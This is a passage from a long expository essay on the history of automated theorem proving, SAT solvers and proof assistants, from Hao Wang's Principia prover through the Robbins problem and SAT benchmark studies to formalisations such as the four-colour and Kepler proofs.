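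Wang then turned to the next five chapters, which add the logical terms "for every" and "there is". An unfinished program proved about 85% of their roughly 150 theorems in an hour. By July 1960, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, he had used a newer IBM machine to prove 376 *Principia* theorems in nine minutes. Coding the theorems had taken him seven hours.

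### What Church's theorem rules out

Statements with "for every" and "there is" belong to first-order logic. Removing connectives until none remain doesn't always work there, because a proof may need the same assumption many times, with no limit that a program could know in advance. Church proved in 1936, and Turing independently, that no method can decide every case.

A modern version of Turing's argument starts by describing any given program in first-order logic, with axioms for how its memory changes at each step and a statement that it eventually stops. The statement follows from the axioms exactly when the program stops. A decision procedure for first-order logic could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Turing had shown that no algorithm can do this.

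A prover is still guaranteed to find any proof that exists if it checks all possible proofs in order of length, but there is no general rule for when it should stop searching. For the same reason, no program can compute a limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof from the length of the statement.

Algebra problems about equations have had a sound and complete proof procedure, a method that finds every proof, since Garrett Birkhoff's work in the 1930s. They still lack a decision procedure, which would settle every question. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of language models on such problems, wrongly attributes part of their difficulty to the lack of any sound and complete proof procedure.

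Wang thought that undecidability mattered little in practice, because nobody tries to settle every question in a field, and a particular question in an undecidable field is often easier than one in a decidable field. Large parts of first-order logic are also decidable. Wang was surprised to find that, after routine rearrangement, every theorem in the relevant chapters of *Principia* belonged to one simple decidable part.

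### Resolution and the growth of clauses

Outside the decidable parts, a prover has to work out what to put in place of the variables, and trying the candidates one by one is hopeless. J. Alan Robinson found a way around this at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, in the summer of 1963, and published it in 1965. His resolution rule works on clauses, which are lists of claims of which at least one must hold. The prover adds the denial of what it wants to prove and looks for a contradiction. To prove that 0 < 2, it could start from three clauses:

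- **Chaining:** x < y is false, or y < z is false, or x < z is true.
- **Next number:** n < n + 1 is true.
- **Denial:** 0 < 2 is false.

Resolution takes a claim that one clause lists as true and another lists as false, finds the most general values of the variables that make the two match, and merges the rest of the two clauses. The chaining clause matches the denial if x = 0 and z = 2, which leaves "0 < y is false, or y < 2 is false". The program hasn't had to guess y. The next-number clause with n = 0 matches 0 < y if y = 1, which leaves "1 < 2 is false". The next-number clause with n = 1 contradicts that, which completes the proof.

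The proof takes three steps, but a program with no way of choosing the right steps will resolve everything with everything. The first round produces four new clauses and the second produces 20 more, and the proof needs two of these 24. Chaining also combines with itself to give longer and longer clauses, and with the next-number clause to give n < n + 2, n < n + 3 and so on forever. If the goal had been 2 < 0, which doesn't follow, the search would never have stopped. For a rough idea of how fast the number of clauses can grow, suppose every pair yields one new clause. Three clauses then become 6, 21, 231, 26,796 and 359 million in successive rounds.

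Resolution is complete, meaning that it will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. That guarantee raised hopes, but according to Wolfram Science's short history, *Automated theorem proving*, it later became clear that the rule would not make theorem proving easy.

### The Lighthill report

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published an assessment of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He gave one general cause for what he saw as the field's disappointments: researchers had not recognised the implications of the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine a program's facts grows far faster than the number of facts. He thought programs did well to the extent that people had built in detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and he saw little promise in general-purpose ones.

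Donald Michie, who led AI research in Edinburgh, wrote a reply that the council printed with the report. He, John McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory also argued with Lighthill in a televised debate. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in a review that researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning, and that Lighthill had ignored the field's goal of understanding how intelligence works. He conceded that too many AI papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining what anyone could learn from it. Funding was still cut, and British AI research shrank to a few universities.

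McCarthy was right that researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion, but they hadn't solved it. For the next two decades, provers got their best results when people tailored them to a narrow subject, much as Lighthill would have expected. The most famous of these results was the solution of the Robbins problem.

### The Robbins problem

In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". If + means "or" and n means "not", two of the equations allow sums to be reordered and regrouped. The third is

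n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

His student Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace it:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Robbins's equation holds in Boolean algebra, where the left side means "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which simplifies to x. The question was whether Huntington's equation follows from it. Neither man could find a proof or a counterexample, and the logician Alfred Tarski later gave the problem to many of his students. Every finite algebra that obeys Robbins's equations is Boolean, so any counterexample would have to be infinite, and a search through finite tables could not find it.

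Progress came from making the target easier. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, recounts that around 1980 Larry Wos of Argonne suggested that Steve Winker look for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Provers easily showed that x + x = x was enough. Winker then proved by hand, with insight from prover runs, that a much weaker condition was enough, namely that some C and D exist with n(C + D) = n(C). The remaining task was to show that every Robbins algebra has such a pair.

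William McCune, also at Argonne, wrote the prover EQP in the early 1990s. It handled only equations, and its basic step was to match one side of an equation with part of another and replace that part with the equation's other side. Reordering and regrouping can put a sum in many forms, which causes enormous waste in such a search, so EQP treated all the forms as the same expression. But two sums can then match in a huge number of ways. In an example from Hurd's 2004 Oxford lecture, *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, x + x + x matches y + z + u + v in 1,044,569 ways. EQP kept only the simplest kind of match, which reduced the choices at this one step by a factor of about 7,500, to 139.

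Throwing away matches made the search incomplete, because it can block every path to a proof. McCune accepted this risk and also discarded every equation above a certain size. A safer restriction stopped EQP from rewriting inside material that an earlier substitution had brought in, since it could have made the same change before the substitution. EQP also used equations to simplify other equations whenever it could.

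According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, adapted from an article by McCune, he ran fourteen searches of several days each, with different settings, using about five weeks of processor time in all. The successful search took about eight days. McCune's own page gives the same time, on an IBM RS/6000 processor with about 30 megabytes of memory, and dates the proof to October 10, 1996. *33 Basic Test Problems* (McCune, 1997), the paper that introduced EQP, still described the problem as open because McCune wrote it before the problem was solved.

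In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, and the proof came 28 years after that deadline. Most of the work is also not counted in the eight days. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes McCune as saying that it was "not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button". McCune ran the program, studied its output, adjusted the settings and ran it again. EQP could not write its proof in a form that a machine could check, so he used the proof to guide Otter, an older Argonne prover, to the same result. A simple checking program then confirmed Otter's proof.

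Few comparable successes followed, perhaps because few open problems are as self-contained. This one fits in three equations and needs no other definitions. Most open questions in mathematics rest on layers of definitions and theorems, and each of these gives a prover more choices at every step. EQP's restrictions were also of little use elsewhere because they suited equations about sums.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, mathematicians studied EQP's proofs carefully but gained little insight into the problem, and as of 2000 every known proof derived from EQP's. A new theorem normally helps people prove others, but this one mostly didn't. Theorem provers did later settle small questions of the same type, such as which single equations are enough to define Boolean algebra.

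### Competitions and the old provers

Since 1996, developers of theorem provers have competed nearly every year at CASC, where their programs get the same problems and time limits. Vampire, a prover developed mainly in Manchester, has won the competition's main first-order division in most years since the early 2000s. One of Vampire's settings, named after the contest, runs a series of strategies for a short time each.

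*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that with a tight overall time limit, Vampire moves on sooner from a strategy that isn't working, and finds some proofs in less than 5% of the time it would need with no limit.

The winning prover doesn't make the others redundant. Bolan and colleagues cite a 2024 study of about 770 problems that Vampire or McCune's later program Prover9 could solve. Both provers solved about 60% of them, and each solved another 20% that the other didn't, even though development of Prover9 had practically stopped years before.

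### Twenty-two million questions about magmas

The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024, was close to an ideal job for such programs. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into one, with no further rules. A law is an equation such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. The project's goal was to determine, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether the first implies the second. No algorithm can answer all questions of this kind for laws of any length, but volunteers and programs answered these by April 14, 2025 and checked the answers in Lean.

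About 37% of the implications are true. Most of them follow from others by chaining or symmetry, so only 10,657 needed a direct proof. Provers found nearly all of these proofs. With its standard settings, Prover9 can prove every consequence of all but a few laws in at most a second.

Disproving an implication requires a counterexample, a magma that satisfies the first law but not the second. Small tables and formulas such as x ◇ y = ax + by provided most of the counterexamples. About two dozen cases needed custom constructions, and the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

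The easy implications were settled within a few weeks of the launch, and by October 16 only 362 were still open, less than 0.002% of the total. Settling these and checking the whole collection in Lean took another six months. Bolan and colleagues also asked which implications hold for finite magmas, and settled all of them except one and its mirror image.

The publicly available language models of 2024 and early 2025 contributed little to the project. They wrote code for its web tools and completed lines of Lean, and in one case ChatGPT guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law. On most of the hard cases, they suggested nothing that the participants hadn't already thought of. Participants had hoped early on that language models would write many of the proofs, but largely used provers instead.

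The provers needed supervision too. Participants sometimes entered a problem wrongly, for example by misplacing a "for every", and got false proofs that seemed to settle the finite question, which their report leaves open. Vampire's output isn't a Lean proof, so the project wrote software to rebuild its steps in Lean.

Experience still mattered as much as it had for McCune. In a side project on laws that define groups, Prover9 took several hours to find a key proof that now takes 0.2 seconds with better settings. For thirteen other candidate laws, runs of up to ten hours found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

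### The same problems in 2026

Tao and Damek Davis, with the SAIR Foundation, turned these questions into a competition in 2026, the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*. In its second stage, programs could call modest language models and had to provide a Lean certificate for every answer. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a Python program that relies on rewriting, derived equations and searches for counterexamples, with a language model only as an optional fallback. The program solved 199 of 200 problems and tied for sixth place, so the test barely separated the leaders. The public results don't show whether the program ever called the language model.

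*A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026) describes another entry, which certified all 1,889 public problems on the team's own machines without calling a language model. Its main tool is a form of superposition, the method Vampire uses for equations.

So the narrow tools remained competitive in this contest, though it gave them an advantage. Its language models were far from the strongest of 2026, and its problems resembled ones that provers had already solved. We can't infer from the contest how the best models would do on magmas. Elsewhere the best models have far surpassed general provers, which never came near a theorem like the Riemann hypothesis. Provers remain hard to beat when a problem consists of a few short equations and its proof is a chain of replacements, because they can try a great many steps quickly and with little computation.

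People now also use general theorem provers to support other methods. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted* (2026) introduces a tool that takes apart the proofs of several provers and combines the best pieces. Tao had asked for an alternative to one unintelligible machine proof, and the prover Twee had found only a 137-step proof. The new tool also gave positive results on a set of 1,431 true implications from the project. In *ALPS* (2026), a test of mathematical creativity, a language model must invent equations that describe an infinite magma obeying a given law. Provers then check that the equations imply the law and that they allow a magma with more than one element.

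## SAT solvers: the shares of better hardware and better algorithms

Unlike the general provers, a SAT solver (SAT is short for "satisfiability") could always finish in principle, by trying every combination of values as a truth table does. But each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so *n* variables have 2^n. Ten variables have 1,024 combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10^90, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that SAT is NP-complete, so an algorithm that was fast on every formula would also give fast algorithms for a large family of other hard problems.

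Solvers nevertheless handle many formulas with tens of thousands of variables. Researchers have kept old solvers and rerun them on shared sets of problems, so SAT is one of the few fields where anyone has measured how much progress came from better hardware and how much from better algorithms.

### How one dead end rules out many

Solvers work on clauses, as resolution does. This small formula has six clauses and five variables, so there are 32 combinations to consider.

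1. b or c
2. not b or not c
3. not d or e
4. not a or not d or not e
5. d or e
6. not a or d or not e

The older method, DPLL, takes its name from Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland, who developed it in the early 1960s. It guesses a value, works out what the guess forces, and backs up when it gets stuck. Suppose it guesses in alphabetical order and tries "true" first:

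- It guesses that a is true, which forces nothing yet.
- It guesses that b is true. Clause 2 then forces c to be false.
- It guesses that d is true. Clause 3 forces e to be true, and now nothing in clause 4 holds. This is a dead end.
- It goes back and makes d false. Clause 5 forces e to be true, and clause 6 fails.
- It goes back further and makes b false. Clause 1 forces c to be true, and both values of d fail again, exactly as before.

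DPLL makes a false only after hitting four dead ends, and then soon finds a solution (b, d and e true, c false). The last two dead ends were unnecessary, because b and c had nothing to do with why the solver was failing. If ten such pairs of variables stood between a and d, the solver would try 1,024 combinations of them and hit 2,048 dead ends before making a false.

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which arrived in the late 1990s, makes the solver trace each dead end to its cause. Clause 4 failed because a, d and e were all true, and clause 3 had forced e to be true once d was. So a and d can't both be true, whatever b and c are. The solver adds this as a seventh clause, "not a or not d", which is the result of resolving clauses 3 and 4.

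After its first dead end, DPLL had ruled out only the 4 of 32 combinations in which a, b and d are all true. The new clause rules out 8. With ten pairs in between, DPLL would rule out 1 in 4,096 combinations and clause learning still 1 in 4. The clause-learning solver then jumps back to its guess about a, skipping b. The new clause forces d to be false, clause 5 forces e to be true, and clause 6 fails. Tracing this second dead end gives the clause "not a", which removes half of all combinations. Clause learning needs two dead ends here and would need no more with ten pairs or a hundred.

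The solver GRASP introduced the method in 1996, and Chaff made it fast in 2001. Chaff's developers noticed that a clause can't force anything while at least two of its claims are still open, so their program tracked only two claims per clause. When guessing, it also gave priority to variables involved in recent dead ends. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a survey article, reports that this combination solved problems from hardware checking up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. Learned clauses fill up memory, so modern solvers regularly delete many of them and have to predict which ones to keep.

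### The Time Leap Challenge

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) separated the effects of better solvers and better computers by running old solvers on a new machine and new solvers on an old one. The old machine, from 1999, had a 467 MHz Pentium III, and the new one, from 2019, had an Intel Xeon that ran at up to 3 GHz. The test set had 200 problems of varied origin and difficulty, and each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. This table gives the number of problems solved.

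| Solver | Year | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old machine solved 77 to 106 problems, and old solvers on the new machine solved 71 to 93. The two groups tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group could solve. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, and that the new solvers had a slight advantage but there was no clear winner. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* cites the same experiment for the claim that algorithmic progress "dominates", which is stronger than these results support.

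Old solvers on the old machine solved an average of 53 problems, and new solvers on the new machine solved an average of 191, an increase of 138. The new machine alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, for a total of 68, so about half of the gain appeared only when both changed. Hardware's share of the progress therefore depends on which improvement is counted first. It is 27 of the 138 extra problems, or 20%, if the machine is counted first, and 97, or 70%, if the solvers are.

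Part of the reason may be the way search trees grow. In the same time, a machine 100 times as fast can search two levels deeper with ten branches at each level, but more than six levels deeper with two. So a method that prunes better also gains more from a faster machine. Some of Fichte and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. They ran a basic DPLL program and a clause-learning program by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written both in the same plain style without hardware tricks. The DPLL program solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on one twenty years newer, while the clause-learning program went from 31 to 98. Economic models of compute and research labour have to make an assumption about this kind of dependence between hardware and methods.

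Another part of the reason is that programmers write for the machines they have. MapleSat19 won the 2019 contest but solved fewer problems on the old computer than CaDiCaL or Glucose, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware contributed. They say that nobody can fully separate the effects of hardware and algorithms, and that their results might not carry over to other problems or solvers. They also excluded many large modern problems because the old machine could not have run them.

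The design probably understates the contribution of hardware for two reasons. Both machines had the same small memory allowance, and each solver used a single processor core, although much of the growth in computing power since the mid-2000s has come from adding cores. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group in Karlsruhe, gives the latest contest results, which offer some evidence of how much extra cores help. The best single-core solver solved 276 problems with a time limit of 5,000 seconds each. Another solver, Mallob, solved 300 on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds each. With 25 times as many cores, Mallob solved only one more problem, but with a fifth of the time limit.

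A more damaging criticism comes from Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), who call the experiment "bogus" in *The SAT Museum* because it did not check the answers. On one problem that has no solution, zChaff reported a solution within 0.1 seconds, without making any guesses, and Grasp made the same mistake. They found further contradictions and say that correcting them makes the new solvers on old hardware look much better. Fichte and colleagues had disclosed that they did not check the outputs, and they promised to address the errors in a longer version. Armin Biere wrote CaDiCaL, so he is not neutral, but a wrong answer is easy to demonstrate here. Because of the errors, the range for the hardware share is probably too high.

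### Steady progress or jumps?

The SAT Museum holds the hardware fixed. Biere and colleagues collected the winners of SAT competitions since 1992, repaired their code and ran them all on the same type of 2016 processor, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. They wanted partly to refute two prominent researchers who had said that the field had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 5,355 problems from past contests. The table shows how many problems each of the selected winners solved.

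| Winner of | Of 5,355 past problems | Of 400 problems from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 831 | 14 |
| 2002 | 1,409 | 49 |
| 2005 | 2,598 | 148 |
| 2008 | 3,027 | 190 |
| 2012 | 3,199 | 201 |
| 2016 | 3,570 | 237 |
| 2018 | 3,640 | 237 |
| 2020 | 3,886 | 276 |
| 2021 | 3,953 | 284 |

The machine never changes, so all of this progress comes from software. Biere and colleagues describe it as mostly slow improvement with a jump every three to five years. On the 2022 problems, the winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 all solved 237, while the 2005 winner solved three times as many as the 2002 winner. The 2005 winner simplified a formula before searching, for example by eliminating a variable and replacing its clauses with combinations that don't mention it, as long as the list of clauses didn't grow. Another jump came around 2020, which Biere and colleagues attribute largely to combining the main search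 with a second kind that starts from a complete assignment and repairs it. They observe more generally that ideas develop separately and produce gains when somebody combines them.

The size of a jump also depends on the problems. On the 2023 problems, that year's winner solved 285 and the previous winner 232, but on the 2022 problems the 2023 winner solved 272 and the previous winner 281. Competitors submit some of the problems, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams in 2023 sent in ones that suited their new techniques. Developers also tune solvers on past contests, which inflates recent solvers' results on older problems. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all take part in the competitions as entrants or organisers and have an interest in showing progress. But the new solvers did better on all of the sets, including ones from long before their time, so I have little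 doubt about the overall direction.

 

Since 2025 AI agents have also been improving SAT solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), agents built on Claude models rewrote five solvers from the 2024 competition over 70 rounds, testing each version on the 2024 problems. The best version solved 347 of the 2025 problems, which the agents had never seen, and the winning human entry solved 334 on the same machines. Most of the easy gains came in the first five to ten rounds. The agents did worse without an initial set of rules written by people. The testing ran on 800 processor nodes, so this improvement in software used a lot of hardware. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers now compete in separate categories and can't win the regular prizes.

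### A proof of 200 terabytes

The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for settling whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) used SAT solvers to prove that no such division exists. The numbers up to 7,824 can be divided this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 can't.

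To translate the problem into clauses, each number gets a variable that is true if the number goes into the first group and false if it goes into the second. Each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, gives two clauses, one requiring at least one of its three variables to be true and the other requiring at least one to be false. After some simplification, the formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses.

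Clause learning alone was too slow, so Marijn Heule and colleagues first split the problem into a million smaller ones. A separate program chose the splits by testing possible guesses and keeping those that simplified the formula most, and clause learning then solved the pieces. They estimated that this would take about 300,000 processor hours with standard settings. Heule then adjusted the constants in the splitting rule by hand, which cut the total to about 35,000 hours, or two days on 800 cores. Getting the same speedup from hardware would have taken eight or nine times as many processors.

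The full proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* estimates that downloading it over a fast connection would take more than three weeks. A person can follow only the last step. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't join either group. The proof that these four numbers must be placed this way is spread across the million cases, and Heule and colleagues don't know whether a proof that people could read exists.

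Nobody has to take the solver's word for it, though. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*

A 2016 paper describes a second check, by a program that its developers had proved correct. The program confirmed all one million cases in 2,608 days of processor time, about twice as long as it took to find the proof. Like any formal proof, the result holds only if the clauses express the right question, but the program that wrote them has only 19 lines.

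### Which questions fit

A question suits a SAT solver if it can be written as a fixed number of yes-or-no choices with conditions on them. For example, engineers ask whether a chip design can reach a faulty state within, say, 50 steps. Planning and software installation produce similar questions, as do many puzzles about arranging or colouring finite collections.

A SAT solver could settle Graham's question, which is about infinitely many numbers, only because the answer was no. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that there is a separate formula for each upper limit. If one formula has no solution, the formulas for all larger limits have none either. If a division of all whole numbers had existed, every formula would have had a solution, and the solver would have had to keep checking them forever. Heule and colleagues conjecture that division into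 three groups, or any larger number, also fails eventually. No single formula can express that general claim, and they think it conceivable that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it.

Statements such as "there are infinitely many primes" don't fit directly either, for the same reason. In principle, one can instead write a formula that has a solution exactly when the statement has a formal proof of at most a million symbols, because checking such a proof is mechanical. But the formula would need variables for every possible symbol in every position, and no solver could get far with such a formula for an interesting theorem.

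A finite problem can still be hard for SAT solvers, which do badly on some random formulas and many from cryptography. The usual explanation for their success on industrial formulas is that these have a hidden structure that clause learning exploits, but researchers can't yet reliably tell in advance which formulas have it.

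## Proof assistants before AI: certain proofs, paid for in expert labour

Most theorems can't be put in a form that a SAT solver can handle, but a proof assistant can handle almost any mathematical statement, because people find the proof and the software only has to check it. From the late 1960s until about 2020, using a proof assistant was the surest way to establish a theorem and one of the most laborious.

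### How a proof assistant works

In 1968, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, the first program for checking general mathematical proofs. The mathematician Thomas Hales writes in *Formal Proof* that Automath eventually checked every statement in Edmund Landau's primer on the real numbers.

The user of a modern system first writes the definitions and the statement to prove. The screen then shows a goal, meaning what remains to be proved, and the facts available for proving it. The user types a tactic, an instruction such as "rewrite this with that equation" or "argue by induction", which replaces the goal with simpler ones. When no goals remain, the kernel checks the whole proof.

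Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, which is also what Martin Davis's program proved in 1954.

```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a)
    (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) : ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b
  rw [ha, hb]
  ring
```

- The first two lines are the statement. Take whole numbers m and n, and assume that m is twice some number (the assumption `hm`) and so is n (`hn`). Then m + n is twice some number c. The word `by` marks the start of the tactics.
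- The first `obtain` line takes the number a out of the assumption about m and gives the equation m = 2a the name `ha`. The next line does the same for n.
- `use a + b` supplies the number c, so the goal becomes m + n = 2(a + b).
- `rw [ha, hb]` rewrites m as 2a and n as 2b.
- `ring` proves 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) by the ordinary rules of algebra.

The user had to supply the only idea in this proof, a + b. Without `ring`, the user would also have had to name the distributive law. In a long proof, people choose the definitions, break the argument into intermediate statements and find the library theorems that justify each step.

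The kernel needs very little built-in mathematics. In HOL Light, a proof assistant that Hales describes, every theorem follows from three axioms and ten rules. One rule is that if a = b and b = c, then a = c.

### The four-colour theorem, 1976 to 2005

Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four colour theorem used a computer to check about a billion cases. They had checked about 10,000 more by hand, making several small errors. Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof in 1995, but it also combined a written argument with computer programs.

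In 2000 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier tried to prove one of the 1995 programs correct in Coq, a French proof assistant now named Rocq. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had described the program's task correctly. Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* that the only way to settle this was to formalise the entire theorem. He finished in 2005, with help from Benjamin Werner on one part.

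The proof uses a list of 633 configurations, or groups of neighbouring regions. Any smallest map that needed five colours would have to contain one of them, but none of them can occur in such a map. To prove that they cannot occur, Gonthier wrote a checking program in Coq's own language and proved once that its "yes" answers were always right. After that, the proof for a configuration with 20 million cases needed only a few lines, because Coq ran the program to check the cases.

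In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier had more trouble with the arguments that relied on pictures than with the computing. He recalls that cutting a map along a ring of regions and gluing it back together looks trivial on paper but was much harder than he expected. He also spent several part-time months reconciling pieces he had written years apart. The finished proof has about 60,000 lines.

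### The odd order theorem, 2006 to 2012

A group is a set with an operation that behaves like adding numbers or combining rotations. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which roughly means one can build it in stages from groups where the order of combining elements doesn't matter. Their proof filled an issue of a journal. It involves no large computation, so a program like Gonthier's checker couldn't shorten it.

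*A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues) describes six years of work by a team of 15, ending in September 2012. The resulting Coq code has more than 150,000 lines, with about 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems. The team followed two books totalling about 250 pages, and each line of text became four or five lines of Coq.

Much of the effort went into things that a reader of those books does without thinking. A mathematician who sees *gh* knows from context which group's operation is meant, and the team designed its definitions so that Coq could work this out too. The most time-consuming part was getting the basic libraries right. Prerequisite theory, such as linear algebra and Galois theory, made up almost 80% of the total length.

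### Kepler's conjecture, 2003 to 2014

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computers. Twelve referees spent years checking it before giving up, and the full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission. In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to check the proof with proof assistants so that it would not depend on referees.

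Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which was finished in 2014. Hales (2024, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*) puts it at about half a million lines and 20 work years. The written part of the original proof has 300 pages, so formalization took more than three weeks of work per page, although the total also includes verifying three large computer calculations.

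Hales spent most of his own time on mathematics. Each week he asked whether rewriting the proof or formalising it would help more, and until shortly before the end he always concluded that rewriting would. At one point the text neared 600 pages and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007, Christian Marchal found a better way of dividing up space, which made the text much shorter. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors along the way.

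Formal checking also took far more computing time. The proof depends on about a thousand inequalities, which Hales's ordinary program could check in about 10 hours. The same job took about 5,000 processor hours in HOL Light, where even a single multiplication has to be proved as a theorem.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment, 2020 to 2022

Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn worked out a proof in one week of July 2019, mostly in his head. The proof was a crucial part of a new foundation for topology, and he wasn't sure it was right. On December 5, 2020, he publicly asked Lean users to check it.

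Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* describes how Johan Commelin, a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, wrote the target statement in Lean, divided the proof into lemmas and posted them on a discussion board. About a dozen mathematicians took the lemmas that suited them. One of them, Bhavik Mehta, spent a week on a single lemma close to his own field. Scholze answered questions throughout. Commelin had thought the project could take a year or more, but by May 29, 2021 the group had verified the part Scholze doubted most. The rest of the theorem took until July 2022.

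The project to formalise Scholze's proof took 19 months, while Flyspeck took more than 11 years. But Scholze's proof was far shorter and had no big calculations, so the difference in time alone doesn't show that formalisation had come to require less labour.

### The de Bruijn factor

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary proof it came from. De Bruijn called it the "loss factor". *Univalent Foundations and the UniMath Library* (2017) quotes his estimate of "something like 10 or 20", even for very careful ordinary text. He noticed that the factor stayed constant over the course of a book.

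The first measurement came from the Automath version of Landau's primer, in 1977. The highest value for any chapter was 6.4, according to *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020). The same paper reports that later measurements were mostly between 3 and 6, though one proof in the paper measured 20 or more. *Formalising Szemerédi's Regularity Lemma and Roth's Theorem on Arithmetic Progressions in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) gives a factor of about four for two major theorems that each take six pages in ordinary notes.

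The factor is higher when the original proof leaves out more steps. In *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021), three sets of results had factors of roughly 25, 21 and 13, because the original papers skipped much of the argument. The factor also depends on how it is measured. *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar* (2012) reports 5.4 for the two raw files but only 3.3 after compressing them, which removes most of the repetition.

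If the factor is constant, a proof that is twice as long takes about twice as many lines to formalise. Proof assistants avoided the b^d growth that limits theorem provers, because a person had already found the proof. Their users instead had to do a fixed and rather large amount of work for every page.

The number of lines in a proof is a poor guide to the expert labour it takes. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2025) reports spending a few weeks on each of four papers, although one proof had 2,150 lines and another had 9,951.

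### Why a page stayed expensive

Bernstein also quotes two older estimates of labour. In 2008 Hales put the standard figure at one week per textbook page. In 2014 Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison wrote that an expert could manage half a page to a page in a long day under ideal conditions. The Mizar project of 2012 took half a week per page. These figures suggest some improvement, but they come from different people working on different mathematics, and the de Bruijn factor barely moved between 1977 and 2022. The QED Manifesto of 1993 forecast that checking a proof would take at most ten times as much work as writing it carefully, according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

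Formalising missing background mathematics took the most labour, as the odd order project shows. Bernstein estimates that two of his other papers would each need a few months of library work before he could formalise the theorems. Rival systems made this worse, because a theorem proved in one usually couldn't be used in another. Researchers formalised the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out, in Isabelle in 2004 and in HOL Light, with a different proof, in 2008. Lean users formalised it again in 2025. Many teams also formalised only what they needed. Apart from Harrison's libraries, most of Flyspeck's lemmas were too narrow for anybody else to use.

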